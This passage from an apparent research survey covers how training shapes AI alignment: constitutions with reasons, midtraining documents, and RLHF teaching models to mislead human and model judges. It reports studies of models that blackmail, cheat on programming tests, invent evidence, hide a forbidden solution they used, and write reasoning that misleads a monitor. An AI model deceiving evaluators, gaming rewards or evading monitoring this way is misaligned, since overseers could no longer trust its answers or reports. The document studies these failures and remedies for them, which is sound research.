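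*Teaching Claude Why* reports no control that keeps each response's recommendation and length but replaces its reasons with irrelevant ones. Such a control would be similar to the random highlights in visual question answering.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran the closest test in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. One of the three works at Anthropic, but they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that writes a reasoning trace. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, be pro-America, and prefer certain cheeses. The first gave no reasons. In the second, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. In the third, the other four rules followed from the pro-America rule. For example, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

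Each version went through training on documents, fine-tuning on conversations, and reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The models learned the reasons well enough to repeat them. For example, the model with the American reasons cited American outcomes when asked why it had made a choice. But the three models differed little on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability. None did better than the original gpt-oss-20b on tests of agentic misalignment like those of Li and colleagues, and the two without substantive reasons did somewhat worse.

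These results do not refute those of Li and colleagues. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed moderate differences. Their reason for avoiding harm is also a poor guide to what counts as harm. Li and colleagues' specification, by contrast, included a long explanation of why an AI should accept being replaced, which is what the tests measured. How good and relevant a reason is may matter more than whether one is given.

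Broad improvements may not require a document full of reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report gains on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. As with Anthropic's results, the developer was testing its own method.

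### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model could memorise the reasons in its specification without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Training on a large corpus that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also blackmailed less often and gave better answers to open questions about values, which suggests that they had done more than memorise the text.

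Training on documents taught the models facts about the constitution better than training on chats with the same content. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models usually acquire knowledge from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. The models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think?", so the training had not fully connected the character in the documents with the assistant. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

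Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), an independent group, found a much wider gap between words and actions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest ship to maximise profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same ship.

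When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This confirms the main finding of the cheese experiment in a larger model. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the two conflicted and the profitable ship was the right answer. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter's rules correctly, and it stated a preference for them over profit about as often as before, so an interview would not have revealed the change.

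This is less fragile than the small number of examples suggests. Choosing the profitable ship fits every example in the altered set, while the charter fits only 98% of them. The other 8,028 examples fit both equally well, so only the 164 distinguish between them. The documents can determine which rule the model learns when the demonstrations fit both equally well, but here the demonstrations fit profit better. In practice, the danger is probably greatest when errors in the demonstrations all favour the same shortcut, as they would if a flawed grader had selected the demonstrations. Errors in different directions also did some harm. When a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit, whatever the documents had taught became weaker.

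Baines and colleagues also examined whether a model would apply rules it had only read about. They fine-tuned it on examples of five of the charter's rules and tested it on the other two. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed models following the two rules with general descriptions. This is a problem for the whole approach, because developers hope a specification will guide a model in situations they cannot demonstrate. The charter experiments tested whether documents can teach rules, but they did not compare a charter that gives reasons with one that does not.

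### New beliefs and old associations

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use an explanation to change what a model would learn from later training. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to cheat on programming tests, for instance by ending the program before the tests run, the model can also become deceptive or hostile in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had largely prevented this wider misbehaviour by stating in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this case, although the model still learned to cheat.

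Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could achieve the same in advance. They used language models to write about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) arguing that cheating of this kind helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. After training on them, Llama-3.3-70B described such cheating favourably and defended the view in debates. But when it then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. On a misalignment scale that combined ten measures, the four training runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. An explanation in the prompt did prevent the spread of misalignment.

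In a further experiment, the documents said that AIs which cheat on tests also judge moral questions by their consequences. The original model did not connect the two. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave more answers based on consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the one between cheating and bad character. The cheese experiment also created a new association, since few people connect cream cheese with a view on trade policy.

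Their corpus may have been too small or too general, and they tested only one model. Still, interviews and debates had indicated that the documents worked, and only the later training showed otherwise. A developer who checks a specification by asking the model about it could make the same mistake.

### Reinforcement learning after the reasons

Fine-tuning is rarely the last stage of training, so the effect of teaching the reasons has to last through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a small Claude model, some of them trained on documents about the constitution, and then trained all of them further with rewards for harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents did better from the start and stayed ahead on the agentic tests, the questions about the constitution and the automated assessment. But these rewards favoured the same behaviour as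 the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it.

The effect of the documents may fade when the rewards are merely unrelated to them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes versions of a model similar to o4-mini that trained on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios about AIs. One version trained on scenarios in which the AIs behaved well, and another on scenarios in which they behaved badly. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. The version trained on good behavior did better on questions close to the scenarios. On realistic agentic tests, both versions scored about the same as a third that had not trained on any such documents.

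The scenarios explained why each AI chose as it did, but they did not teach a specification, and no demonstrations of good behaviour followed them. Li and colleagues had also found that documents have little effect without demonstrations. OpenAI adds that training on such documents might make a model better at recognising tests of its behaviour instead of improving the behaviour. The same could be true of Anthropic's results.

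Khursheed and colleagues tested what happens when the rewards contradict the constitution. They rewarded their models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. In the original gpt-oss-20b, the rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The models trained on a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were at about the same level as the original. When they were also rewarded for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still rose, but only to 65% after 120 steps. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm resisted about as well, so the resistance did not come from that rule.

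The constitution did change how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reasons had nearly eliminated a similar kind of policy misuse, but here the model with reasons did it about as often as the other two. Li and colleagues had not rewarded their models for breaking the rules, and a strong enough reward may teach a model to explain away reasons as easily as rules.

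### Reasons from the start of pretraining

A model's existing associations might be less of an obstacle if the model learned the reasons first. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments in the first person on the text so far and cites relevant articles of a constitution. Another language model wrote the reflections, which averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the pretraining data.

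They compared models that saw the reflections throughout pretraining with models that saw the same reflections only near the end. All the models then received the same fine-tuning. Models that saw the reflections throughout made better choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, while those that saw them late did no better than models with ordinary pretraining. The models that saw them throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. Late reflections were enough to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

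The advantage of early reflections in the dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the dilemmas measured which of two written options a model considered more likely, so they did not test how it would act as an agent. The benefits also depended on fine-tuning that matched the reflections. They shrank when Minder and colleagues used answers from existing datasets instead of ones written in the assistant's intended character.

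## How training comes to reward convincing explanations

Several of the methods above depend on a judge, such as a doctor or a reward model, to score what a model has written. The judge sees the text but not how the model reached its answer, so a reward based on the score measures the judge's approval. Approval can rise because the model gives more right answers or because it explains its wrong answers more convincingly.

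Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever way of writing has won approval, so a model can learn to explain even its wrong diagnoses convincingly without intending to deceive anyone.

### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Suppose a model's diagnoses are right half the time, and judges approve 90% of the reports with right diagnoses. Suppose they also approve 30% of the reports with wrong diagnoses if the explanation is plain, and 70% if it is written to convince. The table shows how many of 100 reports they would approve in each case.

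| | Plain explanations | Convincing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right reports approved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Wrong reports approved | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the diagnoses | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong share of the approved reports | 25% | 44% |

The judges assessed 80 of the 100 reports correctly with plain explanations, but only 60 with convincing ones. An approved report also became much more likely to be wrong. A developer who tracked only approval would still record an improvement of 20 points.

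In general, if a is the model's accuracy, r the share of right answers that judges approve and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, then

approval = a × r + (1 − a) × f

Each extra point of accuracy raises approval by r − f points, and each extra point of f raises it by 1 − a points. At the start of the example, these gains are 0.6 and 0.5 points, so the two routes are about equally effective. To reach 80% approval through accuracy alone, the model would have to improve from 50% to 83%, which may be much harder than learning to write more convincingly. As wrong answers become more convincing, improving accuracy raises approval by less. Once f is 0.7, another point of accuracy adds only 0.2 points of approval. If judges cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, r equals f and improving accuracy does not raise approval. A model that is already very accurate has few wrong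 answers to defend, so it gains little by defending them better.

### Human evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues provided the first controlled evidence of this effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by current standards.

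In the reading task, the model received a passage and a question with two possible answers, chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check the evaluators as well as the model.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions, and the other on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between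 different people's verdicts (0.63).

Thirty-five people then judged the answers to the reading questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

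| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of such answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points for reading and by 18.3 points for programming.

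Training changed the model's wrong answers. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented evidence, including statistics, that evaluators found more believable. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy did improve, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

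### A dispute about the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found two problems with the reading task. The reward models scored each answer without the passage it was about. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

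In the formula above, the model could barely raise a, and the reward models could hardly have detected an increase. So writing more convincingly was almost the only way the model could get a higher reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. When they gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, which it had done when they reproduced the original training. So the original result also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

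Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they cannot say how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this and similar flaws explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They argue that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. They don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

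The reading experiment is therefore good evidence about judges who cannot check an answer, but weak evidence about training in which they can. Cases where judges cannot check still matter, because a developer without the expertise or time to verify an answer has to rely on how well the model argues for it.

### Right answers with a hidden source

Training can reward a misleading explanation even when the answer is right. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. The model used them anyway. When the researchers replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by 18.1 points, while the share of explanations that admitted using the book hardly changed.

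They then scored the answers with an off-the-shelf 27-billion-parameter reward model. It scored right answers higher than wrong ones, and among right answers, it scored those that admitted using the forbidden solution lower. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they give the highest scores to a model that copies the solution and presents it as its own work.

Ferreira and colleagues first isolated the effect of these scores without changing the model's weights. They had the model write up to 16 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy rose from 75.2% with one answer to 93.6% with 16, while the share of answers that disclosed that the model had used the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

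Copying explains only part of this gain. The advantage of having the solution in the book shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, which implies that selection also found more right answers when the solution was missing. In a second task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker, with instructions not to rely on occupational stereotypes. Here selection did increase the influence of the forbidden cue. Stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the effect of naming the occupation grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Admissions rose too, but only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

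The researchers also trained the model with direct preference optimisation. For each problem, they took ten answers and used the highest-scored as the chosen answer and the lowest-scored as the rejected one. In seven of eight comparisons, the model depended more on the cue after this training, without a matching increase in how often it admitted using the cue.

### Telling the reward model about the cue

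A reward model that receives only the text cannot know whether the model used the book. Ferreira and colleagues therefore give it a piece of evidence about the model's behaviour:

1. The model answers the original prompt.
2. It answers the same prompt with the cue removed. For algebra, this means replacing the solution, and for pronouns, replacing "toolmaker" with "person".
3. If the two answers differ, a program adds a sentence to the first one, admitting that it relied on the cue.
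4. The reward model scores the answer with the added sentence.

The reward model needs no retraining, because it already gives lower scores to answers that admit breaking the instructions. For the skin classifier, the equivalent would be to paint over the patch, rerun the classifier, and add "this diagnosis relied on the patch" if the diagnosis changed.

The simple version adds the admission whenever the answer changes, but a model that samples its answers sometimes changes them by chance. The strict version therefore adds it only if the first answer is the one the cue favours and the second is not, so it requires knowing which answer the cue favours. With selection among 16 answers, the strict version closed 41% of the gap between performance with and without the cue for algebra and 71% for pronouns, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple version.

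The table shows the results after training. An explanation counts as unfaithful here if the model gives the cued answer only when the cue is present, but the explanation does not mention the cue. The figures use the majority answer of 16 samples.

| Task and size of reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Simple version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 8 billion | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
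| Algebra, 27 billion | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| Pronouns, 8 billion | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Pronouns, 27 billion | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns. For algebra, it removed only a small part of the increase in unfaithful explanations, and even the strict version left more of them than before training. The ordinary reward did not always increase unfaithful explanations, since the smaller reward model reduced them for pronouns.

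The method also works only if someone knows the cue in advance and can remove it without changing anything else. This is easy for a solution in a book and much harder for a subtle cue that runs through the whole input. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that language models could find protected information and rewrite the prompt without it, but they tested only two tasks, with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

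Having another model read the reasoning during training is not an obvious substitute. Ferreira and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against such a monitor learned to write reasoning that misled it. Like the reward model, the monitor had access only to the text.

### How people respond to explanations

The worked example used invented approval rates. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) measured how explanations affect real decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Each participant received a short table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive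 style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each whether it was correct.

Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive language would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People did follow the AI more often when it gave explanations, but the increase was largest for the neutral ones, and only those differed significantly from showing the AI's prediction alone. The increase tapered off for the extremely persuasive style.

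An analysis the researchers had not planned suggests that the extra reliance did not improve accuracy because much of it occurred when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to ignore it. Those who read extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide.

The researchers asked GPT-4o for a "persuasive" style, but of the three styles, the neutral one swayed readers' decisions most. If that holds more widely, training on approval will favour calm, reasonable explanations over emphatic ones, and developers who look for exaggerated language will miss the problem.

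The experiment has limits as evidence about training. GPT-4o wrote explanations supporting its own predictions when asked, and was not trained with any reward for them. A model trained on people's approval might find more effective ways to explain a wrong answer, as the models studied by Wen and colleagues apparently did. The participants also received feedback after every decision, which may have made them more cautious than readers who never find out whether an answer was right.

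### How model judges respond

In current training, the judge is often another language model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that handle images as well as text. Each judge received a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke false descriptions. The researchers kept the 96 wrong and 84 right answers fixed and varied only the accompanying explanations. The table shows averages across all judges.

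| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications misled the judges as much as deliberately persuasive arguments did, which fits the experiment with people. The rates in the table imply that a plain justification raised the share of all answers accepted from about 67% to 78%, although the answers didn't change. Judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the rise in acceptance and conclude that explanations were almost harmless.

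Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general willingness to accept. The theory defines two quantities:

discrimination = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

threshold = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. For the averages in the table, the formulas give a discrimination of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with plain justifications, a small change. The threshold falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the judges became more willing to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues calculated both quantities for each judge and also found a significant fall in the threshold and no clear change in discrimination.

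The explanation had to support the answer to have this effect. Generic text that gave no specific reasons made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Even among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", between 36% and 39% were accepted once they came with a specific explanation, compared with 10% with generic text.

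Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong ones. On a set of easier questions, they answered 93.2% correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a persuasive one.

Explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by about 20 points on average for the open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations, although GPT-5.6 Luna rejected fewer on another dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question themselves first, increased the average rejection rate for wrong answers, but not for every judge. The conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 points for one model and lowered it by 1.0 for another.

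This experiment did not train any model on the judges' verdicts, and the judges had no reference answer to compare with.

### Why explanations still have to suit their readers

A developer should still consider how readers respond. A complete account of how a neural network classified a photograph would list millions of multiplications, and no doctor could use it. Any useful explanation leaves things out, and what it should leave out depends on the reader.

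Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its form allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. Simplification therefore counts as persuasive, even when nobody is trying to win approval. In one of Herman's examples, a decision tree imitates a more complex model. A tree 40 levels deep may match the model well but be too complex to follow, so the developer removes everything below the tenth level. The shorter tree describes the model less accurately but is more useful to a person.

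People better understand and trust explanations that match what they already believe. If the belief is wrong, an explanation that repeats the mistake may score better in a user study than a faithful one. Researchers then publish and copy the methods that score best, so the bias can grow without anyone intending it. This resembles training on approval, except that the research community, rather than a learning algorithm, selects for what people approve of.

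Herman proposes to create the explanation in two separate steps. The first produces the most faithful explanation possible in a given form, and the second adapts it to the reader. Developers can then measure how much accuracy the second step costs. An alternative is to write the reader's expectations into the objective as a term of their own:

C × Σ (what the reader expects − what the explanation predicts)²

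C lies between 0 and 1 and represents how much readers trust their own judgement over the explanation. Minimising this term pulls the explanation towards what readers already believe, but at least the developer chose its weight and can reduce it. Herman concedes that readers' knowledge is hard to measure, and that any characteristic missing from the objective remains a hidden source of bias.

The paper argues for these ideas without testing them. The first step also requires a way to measure how faithful an explanation is. For a decision tree, a program can compare the tree's predictions with the model's. A free-text explanation needs a reader to make predictions from it, so some researchers reward explanations that help a reader predict the model's behaviour.

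### Persuasion with an opponent

More persuasive arguments can make judges more accurate if someone argues the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but its judges could not read the story at all. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and the judge then chose one. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

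| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive. A model wrote several arguments for each turn, and another model, which like the judge had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. A model judge became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did.

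The difference comes from what happens when both sides improve. Khan and colleagues gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right and the wrong answer, on the scale used for chess players. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is

1 / (1 + 10^((wrong rating − right rating) / 400))

This chance does not change if both ratings rise by the same amount. It is 64% when the rating for right answers is 100 points higher than the rating for wrong ones, and 76% when it is 200 points higher. In the experiments, arguing for the right answer was easier than arguing for the wrong one, and the lead grew as the debaters became more persuasive. With single advisers, by contrast, selection helped those who argued for wrong answers more than those who argued for right ones, and no opponent could point out what they had left out.

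A single adviser still helped people a good deal compared with no help (78% against 60%), but people without help had only the question and the possible answers.

Several features of the experiment favoured the correct answer. A program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified, so debaters could not pass off invented quotations as real. Each question had only two possible answers, and one was clearly right because the researchers kept only questions on which people with unlimited time had agreed. Word limits stopped either side from winning by writing more. The debaters were also models from 2023, and the researchers selected their arguments but did not train the models on the judges' verdicts, so the results do not show what such training would do.

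Debate does not always help. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 experiment in which language models' arguments for different answers did not help people do better on a difficult multiple-choice test. Most explanations also come without an opposing argument. A doctor who gets a lesion report concluding "benign" does not normally get a second report arguing for "malignant", so a model rewarded for the doctor's approval is in the same position as the single adviser.

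## Rewarding explanations that predict the model's behaviour

A doctor reading a lesion report cannot tell whether the classifier relied on the patch, but a developer can test this by painting over the patch and running the classifier again. Ferreira and colleagues gave the result of such a test to a reward model, which still scored the text. Several newer methods base the reward on the test itself, scoring an explanation by its simulatability, which is how well a reader can use it to predict what the model does on related inputs.

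Suppose a classifier labels a mole benign and gives the explanation "the border is smooth and the colour is even". A developer alters four features of the photograph, one at a time, and records whether the label changes.

| Factor changed | Answer flips | Explanation mentions it | Explanation is right about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Border | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Patch | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Colour | No | Yes | No |
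| 4. Size | No | No | Yes |

The explanation is right about two of the four factors, so it scores 0.5. Another version that mentions the same factors would also score 0.5, even if every doctor found it more convincing. Replacing "the colour is even" with "there is a patch beside the mole" would raise the score to 1, although doctors would find the explanation absurd.

In this method, people choose which factors to change, and the model's own answers determine which explanations are right. Nobody has to write the correct explanation, unlike in training on human explanations.

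This simple score is easy to exploit when few factors matter. If only the patch affected the answer, an explanation that mentioned no factors would score 0.75, so a model could earn a good reward by never mentioning any. Researchers prevent this by balancing the training examples or by using measures that give this strategy a score of zero.

### Whether explanations already help prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Most of the tasks were predictions from a short description of a person, for instance whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar case from the same dataset, which differed in at most two features. They did this once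 without the explanation and once with it. The researchers report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. Averaged over the datasets, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across all 18 models.

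Any sensible explanation might help a reader this much, whether or not it reflects the model. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so about nine tenths of it remained. The difference was consistent across five families of models, which suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that other models lack. But any capable model given the answer could have supplied most of what the explanations conveyed.

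Some explanations misled readers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

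With human readers, the benefit was much smaller. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions. They saw its answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without its explanation of the first answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

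On the scale that Mayne and colleagues used, this is a gain of about 5%, lower than the gain for any of their 18 models. The difference in tasks probably explains part of the gap. When two patients differ only in age and chest pain, a criterion stated for the first patient usually applies to the second. In Hong and Roth's questions, the variation often changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. Explanations also helped little on the moral dilemmas that Mayne and colleagues included, where the gain was 6%.

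The results also depend on who reads the explanations. Hong and Roth also had two language models predict answers, and explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people answered, the model judge agreed with the person only about 60% of the time, and chance agreement on yes-or-no questions would be around 50%. Researchers who use a language model as the reader during training may therefore overestimate how much a person would learn from the explanations.

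The rise in confidence shows why a developer should measure readers' predictions instead of asking whether an explanation helped. One participant correctly predicted the model's answer about police officers, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. The participant then wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The explanation was persuasive but lacked the information needed to predict the answer.

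### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, apply the test from the four-factor example to one factor at a time. In their illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers insert the word "secretly", and the model now answers that Jordan wants to take credit. The explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly", because the word changed the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out:

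reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the word and the word changed the answer, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

The researchers chose examples so that the insertion changed the answer in half of them. Always mentioning the word and never mentioning it therefore both earn 0.5 on average. They evaluated the results using the correlation between influence and mention across a whole dataset, which is 0 for either strategy and 1 for a perfect match.

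They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO. For random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. These two figures are less certain because the paper reports the same ones for a different experiment, in which the models learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether the hint had changed their answer.

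The other experiment by Cheah and colleagues shows that a model can detect an influence without disclosing it. With random words, the yes-or-no training raised the correlation between predicted and actual influence to 0.54 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models often wrote that the word had made no difference.

Reinforcement learning also made the explanations shorter, especially those that didn't mention the inserted word. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident, but it gives the reader less information about other influences on the answer. The reward covers only the inserted word, so it doesn't penalise leaving out those other influences.

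Fine-tuning can achieve something similar without a reward. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, hid the words of a text one at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text with the word hidden)

They then trained the model to name the word with the largest influence, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". An explanation passed their test if hiding the word it named changed the answer. For judgements of whether a text was positive or negative, the share of explanations that passed rose from 12% to 30% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 14% to 26% in one with 13 billion. These shares are low partly because one word rarely decides an answer. Even the explanations the researchers constructed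 for training passed only 34% and 30% of the time, so the models' explanations were nearly as good as the ones they were trained on.

### Rewarding reasoning traces that help a second model

Looking for an inserted word works only if the developer knows which word to look for. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead give the model's reasoning trace to a second model, the simulator, which predicts what the first model would answer if the input changed.

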